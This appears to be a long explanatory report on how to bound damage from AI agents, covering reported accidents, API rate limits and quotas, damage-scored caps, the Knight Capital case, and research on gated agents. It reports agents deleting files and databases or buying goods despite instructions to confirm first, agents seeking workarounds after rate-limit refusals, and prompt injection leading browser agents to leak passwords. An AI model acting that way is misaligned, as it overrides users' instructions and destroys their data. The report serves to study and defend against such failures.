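The harm from screen-operating agents looks small beside these losses. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart for about $31, including fees and a tip. OpenAI had designed the agent to ask before buying anything, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

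Operator clicked through web pages at the usual pace for such agents, so someone watching might have had time to intervene while it chose a product and went through the checkout. Once it clicked to place the order, its speed made no difference. The loss was only $31 because Operator was buying eggs, but a single action completed the harm, as in the case of PocketOS's database.

None of the larger accidents described here happened through clicks. In one, Futurism reported, the developer Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's computer desktop, and it deleted photos she had collected over nearly two decades. A person would have dragged the files around, but Claude wrote a script. According to Claude's own explanation, the script ran a deletion command on a folder it had wrongly assumed was empty.

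These cases don't show that clicking is harmless. They are a handful of accidents that became news, and they could easily leave out a serious one that a company kept quiet.

### Which losses would a slower agent have reduced?

The table sorts the cases by whether the agent's speed affected the damage.

| Accident | What one action did | How long the harm went on | What came back | Would a slower agent have done less harm? |
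|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleted a volume with the database and backups | 9 seconds | All the data, about three days later | No |
| Operator's egg order | Bought $31 of groceries | One click | Unknown | No |
| 48,218 live files | Started a clean-up of about 55,550 files | 103 seconds | Unknown | Only without the script |
| Mythic Society | Started deleting everything on the system | About 4 minutes, until Udaya shut it down | Recovery software failed | Only if the command itself had run more slowly |
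| Guillemot's home directory | Ran a test that deleted 700 GB | Until he stopped it, too late | Most of the data | Only if the script itself had run more slowly |
| Accounting loop | Spent about $3 | Under an hour | Unknown | Yes, if the company noticed just as soon |
| OpenClaw | Deleted or archived emails in bulk | Until Yue reached the Mac mini | Emails in the trash, for 30 days | Yes |

Only the last two cases support the idea that a slow agent limits damage, and the accounting loop supports it only conditionally. Yue's case is stronger because she was already trying to stop the agent, so every second of delay between deletions would have saved emails.

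In the three script cases, the scripts and commands ran quickly, but the model may have spent minutes writing them. Switching to a slower model would not help, because the computer would run the same script just as quickly. A company would have to keep the agent from running code freely or slow down the deletions themselves, for instance by having the storage system limit how many files an account can remove each minute.

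Instructions to the agent also failed in most of these cases. Yue told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and the developer on Reddit told Claude Code to leave the original files alone. Crane's project rules required the agent to get an explicit request before running certain destructive commands. OpenAI built a purchase confirmation into Operator. Each of these safeguards would have prevented the harm if the agent had complied. When they failed, slower action might still have limited the harm, but Yue's is the only case where it clearly would have helped. It would have helped the Reddit developer only if the agent had also given up the script.

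### Why counting accidents doesn't reveal the risk

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, reviews more than 7,200 publicly reported incidents involving AI. It verifies 344 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which agents caused damage relevant to businesses. These include deleted databases, unauthorised financial operations, runaway API spending and service outages, so PocketOS's accident belongs to a common type. No outside attacker was involved in 188 of the cases, so agents can do serious harm without one.

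But a count of accidents isn't a measure of risk. The number of reports depends on how often people use each interface, how often a task goes wrong, and how often anyone makes the accident public. To compare the interfaces, one would need all of these:

$$\frac{\text{API reports}}{\text{screen reports}} = \frac{\text{API tasks}}{\text{screen tasks}} \times \frac{\text{accidents per API task}}{\text{accidents per screen task}} \times \frac{\text{share of API accidents reported}}{\text{share of screen accidents reported}}.$$

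Public reports give the ratio of reported API accidents to reported screen accidents, but they don't show which kind of task is more likely to end in an accident, which is the comparison that matters. Suppose that a collection had ten accidents through APIs or commands for every accident through a screen, and that people reported both kinds equally often. If agents did the same number of tasks through each interface, an API task would be ten times as likely as a screen task to end in an accident. If agents did 20 times as many tasks through APIs, an API task would be only half as likely to do so.

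Agents' usage is probably lopsided toward commands and files. Nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic examined on its public API were software work, which coding agents do largely through commands and files. Such heavy use would lead to many accidents with commands even if each command were fairly safe. A collection of accident reports can't be used to count the tasks that went well.

The share of accidents that get reported probably also differs between agents that use screens and those that use APIs. Fast losses make good stories, and "nine seconds" and "103 seconds" both appeared in headlines. An agent that clicks the wrong tab and then goes back doesn't make the news. Slow errors that look like ordinary work may never appear in a collection of accidents. Screen-operating agents would be expected to make this kind of error, so the record may understate the harm they do.

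Cyera had to decide which of 7,200 incidents to include in its collection. It looked for cases relevant to businesses, which could leave out accidents involving a grocery order or somebody's private inbox. Cyera also sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits when companies worry about their agents. This is no reason to think that it invented cases, but another firm might have chosen different ones.

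The individual accounts have their own weaknesses. Crane posted in the middle of a crisis, before Railway had recovered anything. A database that relied on his post alone would record a permanent loss. Abdelwahab works for the company that Crane was blaming. Churchill's version of the accounting case is second-hand. The agents' own explanations deserve even less trust. Cursor's agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be true, but a model composes such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and the explanation may not match what led to the action.

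An experiment could separate speed from the other causes. Researchers could give the same agent the same error-prone jobs on test accounts, once through the screen and once through an API, and vary how long it waits between actions. They would record how much damage it had done by the time a supervisor stopped it. Reflex's comparison of the two interfaces shows the setup is feasible, but Reflex timed successful work and didn't measure damage.

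## What do ordinary API rate limits and quotas bound?

A script can delete records only as fast as the service holding them accepts its requests. Most large services set a *rate limit*, a ceiling on requests within a short period. Many also set a *quota*, a ceiling on total use over a longer period, such as a day. Both apply to every program that calls the service, so they can slow an agent's script even if nobody has noticed that it has gone wrong. How much protection they give depends on what the provider counts and how high it sets the ceilings.

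### The token bucket

Stripe, Amazon EC2 and many other services use a method called the token bucket. The tokens here are only a count, and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model reads. Each caller has a bucket that holds at most *B* tokens and refills at *ρ* (rho) tokens a second. A request costs *c* tokens, often just one. When a request arrives, the service takes these steps:

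1. It adds the tokens that have built up since the last request, but never fills the bucket beyond *B*.
2. If the bucket holds at least *c* tokens, it removes *c* of them and carries out the request.
3. If the bucket holds fewer than *c*, it refuses the request.

Over *t* seconds, a caller can spend the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, which are at most *B*, and the tokens that arrive during that time, which are at most *ρt*. The number of requests the service accepts is therefore at most

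$$\left\lfloor \frac{B + \rho t}{c} \right\rfloor.$$

The capacity *B* allows a short burst, and the refill rate *ρ* sets the pace that a caller can keep up afterwards.

AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* lists the figures for EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers. For DeleteVolume, which deletes a virtual disk, the bucket holds 100 tokens and gains five a second, and each request uses one. If a faulty script sends 20 of these requests a second, the bucket loses a net 15 tokens a second and runs out after about 6.7 seconds, when the script has deleted 133 disks. EC2 then accepts five requests a second and rejects the other 15. After a minute, the script has deleted 100 + 5 × 60 = 400 disks, compared with 1,200 without the limit.

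That is a large reduction for a company with thousands of disks. A company with 50 would lose them all in two and a half seconds, before the script reached the limit. PocketOS lost its database when an agent deleted one volume at another provider, and a token bucket would have allowed that request too.

### Windows, concurrency limits and quotas

Some services use a fixed window instead. They count a caller's requests in each minute or hour and reset the count when the next one begins. With a limit of 100 deletions a minute, a script could make 100 just before 10:01 and another 100 just after it. A sliding window prevents this by counting requests over the most recent 60 seconds, so no 60-second period can contain more than 100 deletions.

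A concurrency limit caps the number of requests in progress at the same moment. Stripe's *Rate limits* gives a default of 50 for real payments. How many requests per second this allows depends on how long each one takes. If each takes half a second, the limit allows 100 a second, and if each takes a twentieth of a second, it allows 1,000. Concurrency limits therefore restrain slow, demanding requests much more than quick ones, and deleting a single record is often quick. Tarjan, who worked as an engineer at Stripe, explains in *Scaling your API with rate limiters* that the company wanted a concurrency limit because some requests used a lot of processing power, and users who got tired of waiting sent them again, which slowed the servers even more.

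Quotas over a day or longer can limit slow agents as well as fast ones. Gmail limits how much mail a user can send each day, and Google's *Resolve errors* explains that all of the user's programs share this limit, including Gmail's web page. An agent therefore can't get a second allowance by clicking Send instead of calling the API. But Gmail can take several minutes to start refusing messages after a user exceeds the limit. A script could submit many more messages in that time, although Gmail might not deliver them.

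### After a refusal

A service usually refuses a request over its rate limit with the standard web error code "429 Too Many Requests". The reply often includes the number of seconds to wait. An example in *Rate limiting*, from the payment company Mollie's API documentation, has a one-second wait and a message to slow down.

If the reply doesn't give a waiting time, the caller can use exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure. Google recommends that Gmail programs wait about one second before the first retry, two before the next and then four, up to a maximum that is typically 32 or 64 seconds. In seconds, the wait after *n* earlier retries is

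$$\min(2^n + \text{random},\ \text{maximum}),$$

where the random part is at most one second. It keeps many programs that failed together from all retrying at the same instant.

Waiting and retrying eases the load on the server but still lets a harmful job finish. If a script written to delete 10,000 customers hits a limit, it will wait, try again and eventually delete them all. AWS's programming libraries retry automatically, so the refusals may not be reported to the model that wrote the script. Stripe's libraries return rate-limit errors to the caller, which gives an agent a chance to reconsider, but those errors concern only the speed of requests and don't indicate that the agent has picked the wrong customers.

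GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* warns that GitHub may ban an integration that keeps sending requests while over the limit. An agent that waits for the limit to reset won't trigger the ban.

### How much can a script delete in a minute?

The table shows how many objects a script could delete in its first minute on each of four services without exceeding its limits. The totals are based on the published limits and ignore any delay in the services.

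| Service | Limit that applies | Deletions in the first minute | Which requests count together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 6,000 units a minute; a bulk deletion costs 50 | About 100,000 messages | One user's, within one developer project |
| GitHub | 900 points a minute, at 5 points per deletion | 180 of one kind of object | One user's, across their access tokens and most apps |
| Amazon EC2 | 1,000 servers at once, then 20 a second | 2,200 virtual servers | One account's, within one region |
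| Stripe | 25 requests a second of any one type | 1,500 customers | One account's |

GitHub also limits most users to 5,000 requests an hour. A script making 180 deletions a minute would reach that limit in about 28 minutes and then have to wait for the next hour. Many organisations have fewer than 5,000 repositories, so the script could delete all of them before it had to wait.

Stripe's limit would help a larger company. At 25 deletions a second, a script would take a little over half an hour to delete 50,000 customers, and someone who stopped it after ten minutes would save 35,000 of them. Without the limit, a script running at 480 a second, close to the speed of the clean-up on the Reddit developer's computer, would delete all 50,000 in 104 seconds. A shop with 1,000 customers would lose them all in 40 seconds even with the limit.

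### Emptying a Gmail mailbox

Google measures Gmail use in quota units and charges a different number for each type of request. A project, meaning a developer's registered application, can use 6,000 units a minute on behalf of one user. A batchDelete request costs 50, so a script can send 120 of them a minute. If each request can list 1,000 message IDs, the maximum given in Nylas's guide, the script could delete

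$$\frac{6000}{50} \times 1000 = 120{,}000$$

messages a minute.

The script has to find the message IDs first. In the guide's example, each search request uses five units and returns 500 IDs. Two searches and one deletion request then use 60 units per 1,000 messages, which lowers the maximum to 100,000 messages a minute. Clearing 25,000 messages would use 1,500 units, or a quarter of one minute's allowance. The agent could do this without evading the quota or triggering a 429 reply.

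In Guan and colleagues' study, people performed about 0.56 actions a second on simple web controls. At that pace, someone who needs two clicks per message would delete about 17 messages a minute, so the quota lets a script go almost 6,000 times as fast. Selecting 50 conversations at a time would raise the person's rate to about 840 a minute. With Gmail's option to select every conversation that matches a search, the person could clear the mailbox in seven actions, or about 12 seconds, and the API quota doesn't count those clicks.

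The quota wouldn't slow a model that decides on each deletion separately. A single deletion uses 10 quota units, so Gmail allows 600 deletions a minute. At 0.4 calls a second, Claude Sonnet would make 24 deletions a minute, or 4% of the limit.

Google's prices also have little to do with how much harm a request can do:

- Permanently deleting one message costs 10 units, while moving it to the trash, where the user can still recover it, costs 20.
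- Reading one message in full costs 60, slightly more than deleting 1,000 messages in bulk.
- Creating a mail filter costs 5, though a bad filter could go on hiding messages for months.

### Limits set by server load

These numbers make more sense as a way of sharing servers. AWS says it limits EC2 requests to help the service perform well and to ensure fair use among customers. In its general advice to developers, AWS recommends load testing, which means deliberately sending a service heavy traffic to find out how many requests it can handle. GitHub and Stripe also mention preventing abuse, but they pair it with keeping the service available or stable.

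A limit of this kind has to be high enough for the busiest honest customers. Tarjan advises developers to run a new limiter silently at first to see which requests it would block, and then to choose a threshold that keeps the API running without disrupting customers' existing use. Stripe allows short bursts above the limit so that shops can get through flash sales. A mistaken deletion at a small company will usually fit well within a limit chosen this way.

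Tarjan also recommends that rate limiters *fail open*, meaning that the service keeps accepting requests if the limiter breaks. This is sensible for a company that would otherwise turn away payments because of a minor bug. If the limiter is meant to guard against destructive agents, it would be safer for the service to refuse deletions until the limiter works again, even though this would delay legitimate ones.

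When Stripe's servers are overloaded, they drop the least important requests first. Tarjan ranks requests from most to least important as creating charges, making other changes, reading data, and tests. This ranking protects Stripe's customers from losing sales. Someone trying to limit damage would probably want the reverse order, because a delayed read is usually easier to fix than an unwanted change.

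The same priorities apply to refunds. Stripe's *"rate_limit" error when creating bulk API requests* tells businesses to run mass refunds at only part of their maximum rate so that new charges can get through at the same time. It doesn't cite the risk of refunding the wrong customers as a reason.

### Counting requests, reads and writes

Most rate limits cap the number of requests, regardless of how many objects each request affects. For example, GitHub allows 3,000 requests a minute for Git LFS, a system for storing large files. Each request normally covers 100 files, so by GitHub's calculation a user can upload or download 300,000 files a minute.

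For a few types of request, EC2 makes an exception and keeps a separate bucket that counts the servers affected. One request to delete 1,000 servers empties that bucket just as four requests for 250 each would, so bulk operations don't get around this limit as they usually get around rate limits. But the numbers still seem to be based on Amazon's workload. Once the bucket is empty, a customer can launch only two servers a second but can permanently delete 20, presumably because a new server uses Amazon's equipment and a deleted one frees it. Stopping a server, which the customer can reverse by starting it again, has the same limit as deleting it.

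Many services also set the same rate limit for reading data as for changing it. Checkout.com allows 100 reads and 100 writes a second (*API rate limits*, 2025). Stripe's limit of 25 requests a second applies both to looking up a customer and to deleting one. Stripe also caps reads at 500 for each payment a business processes, averaged over 30 days, but it has no such quota for writes.

GitHub and EC2 limit changes more strictly than reads. On GitHub, most changes count five times as much toward the limit as reads do. On EC2, the usual bucket for reads refills at 20 tokens a second, compared with five for most changes. Neither scheme takes much account of how important a particular change is. EC2, for example, has the same limit for creating a snapshot (a backup copy of a disk) as for deleting one.

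### Several keys, users and agents

A rate limit applies to one key, user or account, so an agent that can act under several of them may get several allowances. Gmail's limit of 6,000 units a minute applies to each user within a project. An application that manages 200 employees' mailboxes could therefore use 1.2 million units a minute, which is also Google's limit for the whole project. A faulty script with access to all those mailboxes could delete 20 million messages a minute. Google suggests dividing work among several Gmail accounts to deal with some 429 errors.

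EC2 keeps separate buckets for each region, a geographical group of data centres. If a company's servers are spread across four regions, a script with full access can send four times the usual burst of requests.

Extra API keys don't always raise the limit. GitHub counts requests from all of a user's personal access tokens together, along with those from most apps acting for that user. Mollie applies one limit to all of a merchant's keys, and Checkout.com applies its limits to the whole account. Five agents sharing one of those accounts could make no more requests than one agent could. But GitHub gives an app a separate allowance of at least 5,000 requests an hour for each organisation that installs it, so an agent that controls an app installed in ten organisations could make 50,000 requests an hour.

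The bound from the token bucket can be combined with the earlier formula for damage. Suppose an agent has *m* allowances that the service counts separately, each request can damage *b* objects, and somebody stops the agent after *T* seconds. With *N* objects in reach, the damage is

$$D \leq \min\Bigl(N,\; m \times b \times \Bigl\lfloor \frac{B + \rho T}{c} \Bigr\rfloor\Bigr).$$

A rate limit controls only how many requests each allowance accepts in a given time. Even a strict limit, with a bucket of ten tokens and a refill of one token a second, accepts 610 single-token requests in ten minutes. If each request can delete 1,000 records and the agent has five allowances, it could delete just over three million records in that time. A company can lower that total by reducing the number of allowances or the number of records each request can delete, or by stopping the agent sooner.

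### Loops, leaks and bills

Rate limits and quotas work much better against harm that takes many requests. Tarjan reports that Stripe's limiter rejected millions of requests in one month, especially from runaway test scripts. An agent stuck in a loop can behave much the same way.

The limit still has to be low enough to stop the agent. The agent in Churchill's accounting case made about four paid calls a second, so a limit of 25 a second like Stripe's would have let it continue. An hourly limit of 5,000 requests like GitHub's would have stopped it about a third of the way through its 15,000 calls and $50,000 bill, but only until the next hour. A daily quota of 5,000 would have stopped it at the same point until the next day, giving someone much longer to notice.

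Companies can sometimes set such a quota themselves. Google lets a project's owner lower the project's API limit, and Gmail then refuses requests above it with a "Daily Limit Exceeded" error. The standard daily figure of 80 million units is much less useful for this purpose, because it is only the level above which Google plans to charge for use. It would be enough to delete 1.3 billion messages.

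A tight quota also creates a new problem, because an agent can use it up. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), lists using up a victim's quota as a possible aim, alongside running up bills, which it calls "Denial of Cash". This can also happen without an attacker. On GitHub, one looping agent can use all 5,000 of its user's hourly requests and leave the user's other programs unable to work until the hour ends. That disruption usually costs less than an unlimited bill.

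Gmail's quota slows mass copying more than mass deletion. Reading a full message uses 60 units, so a script that reads messages one by one can copy at most 100 a minute. At that rate, copying a mailbox of 50,000 messages would take more than eight hours, while deleting them would take about 30 seconds. The script might go faster by fetching whole conversations, each of which uses 120 units however many messages it contains. The quota doesn't stop a thief who wants a single password-reset email, because reading it takes only one request.

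This protection against copying seems to be deliberate. Google revised its quotas for Gmail, Calendar and Drive in May 2026, after it launched new tools for connecting agents to them. It cited API abuse and "unintended large-scale data egress", meaning large amounts of data leaving by accident. It expects fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard allowance. The new quotas applied first to new projects, and older projects kept theirs for at least 60 days. So at least one large provider now sets limits partly with agents in mind, though deleting mail still uses little of the quota.

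*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway, a program that stands between agents and a company's software and checks every request. The gateway must enforce rate limits, and the specification recommends separate quotas for each tool and each customer organisation. Zhu and colleagues argue for these limits on the assumption that agents will sometimes call the wrong tool or retry unexpectedly, and that somebody may steal an agent's key. Checking the key won't stop a thief, because the stolen key is valid, but a rate limit at least restricts what the thief can do before the company cancels it.

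They also protect the company's capacity to process requests, because resource-intensive searches, bulk exports and constant checking for updates can all run up costs. A separate rule limits how many days of records one search can cover. This matters because a cap on requests does little to prevent mass copying if a single request can return ten years of transactions.

To prevent destructive changes, OpenPort saves the agent's request as a draft by default and has a person review it, rather than relying on rate limits. That choice seems right, but Zhu and colleagues tested whether software follows the specification, not how much damage the limits would prevent in practice.

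Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of browser agents in *Mind the Web*. They planted instructions in web pages and got four agents to leak passwords, post comments as the user and reload pages endlessly, among other things. One defence they propose is to limit how many actions an agent can take in a given time or on a given task. Unlike an API provider's limit, this would apply to the agent itself, so it would cover clicks too.

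The allowance could also depend on the job. An agent asked to summarise a page should need very few actions, so the software could interrupt it if it began visiting other sites and posting comments. Shapira and colleagues didn't test this, but they expect it to work particularly well against endless reloading. They warn that a strict limit could get in the way of tasks that need exploration.

Shapira and colleagues list rate limiting as relevant to seven of their nine types of attack, which seems generous. One of the seven turns on the user's camera by having the agent join a video meeting. That might take only a few clicks, and a limit low enough to prevent it would also prevent most useful work. They acknowledge that rate limiting may not prevent "a single high-impact action".

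## How can limits count damage instead of requests?

An agent can delete one customer record or 50,000 with a single request, and a limit on requests counts both deletions the same. A limit on damage would count the larger one far more heavily. To set such a limit, a company needs to give each action a damage score and cap the total score an agent may accumulate on one task.

### Pricing an action

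A simple price depends on how many objects an action changes, how valuable each one is, and whether anyone can restore it:

$$\text{cost}(a) = \sum_{i} v_i \times u_i.$$

The sum covers every object *i* that action *a* changes. The object's value in points is *v*, and *u* is higher if nobody can reverse the change.

Suppose a company with 50,000 customer records asks an agent to delete 200 duplicates. It sets these prices for moving a record to the recycle bin:

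- 1 point for a record with no active subscription, which includes the duplicates (30,000 records)
- 10 points for a customer with an active subscription (19,990 records)
- 1,000 points for each of its ten largest customers

Permanent deletion uses ten times as many points. The company caps the task at 300 points, which is 100 more than the duplicates require. These point values are invented for illustration.

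### One balance for the whole task

A program between the agent and the company's software, here called the gate, holds the balance and applies these rules:

```
balance = cap            # one balance, shared by all agents on the task

for each proposed action:
    objects = everything the action would change
    cost = sum of value × permanence over those objects

    in one uninterrupted step:
        if cost > balance:
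            stop every agent on the task and call a person
        balance = balance - cost

    run the action on exactly those objects
    refund any object that the service confirms it left unchanged
```

The agents can't edit the balance or the prices, and starting again doesn't restore what they have spent.

The system has to check the remaining damage allowance and deduct from it in one step, because several sub-agents may act at once. If five sub-agents each saw 300 points available and used them all before the allowance was updated, they could do 1,500 points of damage. They could do the same amount if each had its own 300-point allowance.

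The gate also deducts from the agent's allowance before the action runs. Salesforce keeps processing a bulk job after the agent's session ends, so a gate that deducted deletions as they happened might not detect that the agent had exceeded its allowance until it was too late to stop the job. With this algorithm, the allowance must cover every record in the file before Salesforce receives it.

To count what a database deletion would remove, the gate can first run the deletion's condition as a search, then delete only the records it found. It also has to count linked records that the database would delete automatically, such as a customer's invoices or orders. If the gate can't count what an action would change, the safest rule is to stop and call a person.

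All of this works only if the agent has no other way to reach the records. If it has a command shell with network access, the company would have to put the gate in front of the service or block that access.

### The clean-up and the mistake

The table shows what happens when the agent deletes the right records and when a faulty filter matches all 50,000.

| What the agent tries | Cost | Result with a 300-point cap |
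|---|---|---|
| Move the 200 duplicates to the recycle bin, 50 at a time | 50 per batch | All four batches run, leaving 100 points |
| Move all 50,000 records with one command | 239,900 | The gate refuses, and no records move |
| Move all 50,000 in batches of 50, starting with inactive records | 50 per batch | Six batches run, and the gate stops the seventh |
| Move all 50,000 in batches of 50, starting with active customers | 500 per batch | The gate refuses the first batch |
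| Permanently delete the 200 duplicates in batches of 50 | 500 per batch | The gate refuses the first batch |

In the worst of the three mistaken runs, the company has to restore 300 inactive records. A script making 480 deletions a second would reach that point in about 0.6 seconds, and a screen agent making 0.05 a second would take 100 minutes. Both would do the same damage. If *C* is the cap and *p* is the lowest price of any record, the number of damaged records is at most

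$$\min\left(N,\ \left\lfloor \frac{C}{p} \right\rfloor\right).$$

Unlike the earlier damage formula, this bound doesn't include the agent's action rate or the stopping time, because the gate stops the agent without waiting for anyone to notice a problem.

The cap also makes permanent deletion harder than reversible deletion. An agent that tries to permanently delete the duplicates needs a person's approval, even though it has chosen the right records.

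Some legitimate jobs are much larger than 200 records. If the company wants to remove 20,000 inactive customers, somebody has to set a cap of at least 20,000 points beforehand or approve the job when the gate stops it. This is easy for a planned job but harder when nobody knows the size in advance, as with a request to "clean up old accounts". In that case, the gate can count the matching records and require confirmation of the number from a person before deleting any.

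A cap doesn't check whether the agent has picked the right records. If the agent deletes 200 genuine but inactive customers instead of the duplicates, the deletions still total 200 points and the gate allows them. The point values help when the mistake involves more valuable records, because an agent that deletes active customers one at a time has to stop after 30.

### Knight Capital and the Market Access Rule

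Stockbrokers in the United States already have to check cumulative limits before their computers can trade. An accident at Knight Capital shows what can happen when a firm has a limit but doesn't enforce it automatically.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, describes the accident at Knight Capital in its 2013 order against the firm. A technician missed one of eight servers that were meant to get new trading software. On 1 August 2012, old code on that server began sending orders without keeping track of how many shares it had already traded. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. It made over four million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight with unwanted positions of roughly $6.65 billion. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

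Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which made more orders go wrong.

The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to any automatic control that would block further orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit within the first second.

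The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, was already in force at the time. The rule requires brokers to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. Brokers must also reject individual orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and fined it $12 million.

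Several features of the rule would suit AI agents. It limits both the total and the size of each order, so one huge order can't get through just because the day's total is still low. The broker has to control the checks itself, much as a company should keep the gate out of its agents' reach. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said brokers should count orders as they enter them, before the trades go through, because exposure can build up very quickly. The algorithm above deducts points before an action for the same reason.

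The harm an agent does is much harder to price than a broker's positions. A broker can add up positions in different stocks because each has a price in dollars. A deleted customer record has no market price, and its cost depends on what that customer would have spent, whether a copy exists and how long staff take to restore it. A broker can also sell unwanted shares, perhaps at a loss, but a company can't make a document confidential again after strangers have read it.

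Rough point values can still be useful. If the company assigns 5 points to each active customer when it should assign 10, an agent could delete 60 of them before stopping instead of 30. Leaving something off the list is a more serious mistake, because an agent can change any number of objects that have no point value. The gate should therefore assign a high value to anything that isn't on the list.

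### Taking limits from the user's request

A company with many different tasks can't set every limit by hand. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) present a system that derives limits from the user's request and from earlier runs of similar tasks. Most of them work at Perplexity, an AI search company. They build on a 2004 report in which JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed that access decisions should take acceptable risk into account.

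RATION uses a language model to turn the user's request into rules for particular tools. For example, if the user writes, "Email the report to alice@example.org, using at most two messages," the rules allow only Alice's address as a recipient and at most two calls to the email tool in total. A request can also set a limit for each action, such as $200 per transfer. The model may use only what the user has stated, and it writes the rules before the agent starts and reads any webpage or email that could contain an attacker's instructions.

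Most requests don't include such limits, so RATION also sorts tasks into categories and analyzes past runs without attacks. For each category, it lists the tools that agents used and records how many tool calls they made, how many of those calls changed data or contacted someone, and how many tokens the model used. It sets a threshold for each of these three counts at the 95th percentile, which about one ordinary run in 20 would exceed. With fewer than 20 past runs, it uses the highest value so far.

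During the task, a program with no language model checks every proposed tool call. It blocks calls that break the user's stated limits or use a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed one of the thresholds from past runs, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads.

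| Benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION stopped most attacks and had only a small effect on ordinary work. Of the 13 other defences in the main comparison, only one stopped more attacks than RATION on DTap, the hardest benchmark. That defence, which filters the agent's tools, let 11.2% of attacks succeed, but the agent finished only 27.3% of its tasks under attack. On every benchmark except DTap, the researchers used GPT-4.1, an older model, partly because they needed one that attackers could still fool fairly often.

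They also added RATION's rules one group at a time, which shows how much the cumulative limits contributed. On AgentDyn, the user's limits on individual actions cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding the user's cumulative limits lowered it to 9.1%, then the list of allowed tools lowered it to 5.9%, and thresholds from past runs lowered it to 1.4%. But those thresholds also reduced task completion without attacks from 70.0% to 63.3%. On DTap's telecom tasks, cumulative limits lowered the attack success rate only from 17.2% to 14.7%, and the thresholds didn't lower it any further. Cumulative limits can add a good deal of protection, but the amount depends on the tasks.

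RATION also helped when nobody was attacking. In one test, agents requested a webpage and got a "not found" error. Without RATION, they did something unsafe in 10 of 12 tasks, mostly by searching parts of the site that the user hadn't asked about. In a second test, the service refused requests because of a rate limit, and agents without RATION did something unsafe in 2 of 18 tasks. RATION prevented all of these unsafe actions. The samples are small, but they show that a refusal meant to slow an agent down can lead it to look for another way to do the task.

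RATION counts calls, tokens and numbers that appear in tool requests, so it doesn't directly measure damage to records. If an agent deletes 50,000 customer records with one condition, RATION counts a single data-changing call against the thresholds from past runs. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their system has less to check when a tool accepts free-form commands, and they suggest that developers add measures suited to their own field. A company could add a measure of the number and value of affected records, using the prices above.

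### Limits that raise themselves

RATION keeps a limit stated by the user fixed, but it raises a threshold from past runs by half each time it prompts the agent to reconsider, to avoid interrupting repeatedly at the same level. A threshold of 20 changes would rise to about 150 after five interventions and to more than 1,100 after ten. An agent that persisted could therefore far exceed what is normal for the task. Du and colleagues designed this version for tests with no people involved, and they expect products with a user present to ask the user instead.

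Seeing too many prompts may not make a person any stricter. To reduce the number, Huang and Zhou recommend automatically blocking dangerous actions and allowing low-risk ones, and sending only the rest to a person. A cumulative cap can reduce the number further, because the user gets a prompt only when the task has used up its allowance.

The prompt should also make the mistake easy to see. "This task was expected to delete 200 records and now matches 50,000" is much more informative than "Allow the agent to continue?" An approval should apply only to that task. If each approval permanently raises the cap, the cap could soon be too high to prevent a disaster.

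A company might instead set a very high cap from the start to avoid interruptions. With a million points for each task, the agent in the example could move every customer record to the recycle bin and still have most of its balance left. Past runs are a better guide. Du and colleagues set their thresholds at the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile and the maximum from past runs, and the share of successful attacks changed by less than one percentage point. Companies may therefore be able to choose a fairly generous threshold without letting many more attacks succeed, at least when users' stated limits provide most of the protection.

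The right cap also depends on what the agent may do. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that help run networks and computer systems, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) recommend tying an agent's budget to its level of autonomy. They find fairly strong evidence that agents can look up information and diagnose faults with suitable tools, but much less complete evidence about agents that change the systems. A company that lets such an agent make changes has little research to help it choose a cap, so starting with a low one would be sensible.

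### Can delegation enlarge the blast radius?

An agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which may delegate again. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, proves that, under certain conditions, no agent in such a chain can reach more than the agent above it. The proposed system, like the gate described earlier, checks every action from outside the model.

The system gives each resource a score between 0 and 1. By default, this score is

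$$\text{blast}(r) = 0.4 \times \text{scope} + 0.4 \times \text{irreversibility} + 0.2 \times \text{sensitivity}.$$

Scope reflects how many people or systems depend on the resource. All three factors range from 0 to 1. Muruaga's examples include 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal data and 0.88 for a production database. Each agent has a limit on its total score, and the system deducts each action's score from that limit before the action runs.

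An agent's maximum blast radius, in Muruaga's definition, is the set of resources that it has permission to use and whose scores fit within its remaining budget. The proof compares the sub-agent's set with that of the agent that delegated to it:

1. The sub-agent receives only permissions that the first agent already has.
2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than the first agent's.
3. The sub-agent starts with everything the first agent has already spent counted against it. Its remaining budget is therefore no larger.
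4. Any resource that fits within the smaller budget also fits within the larger one. The sub-agent's set therefore contains nothing that is missing from the first agent's set.

The same argument applies each time an agent delegates, so the set can shrink or stay the same along the chain but can't grow.

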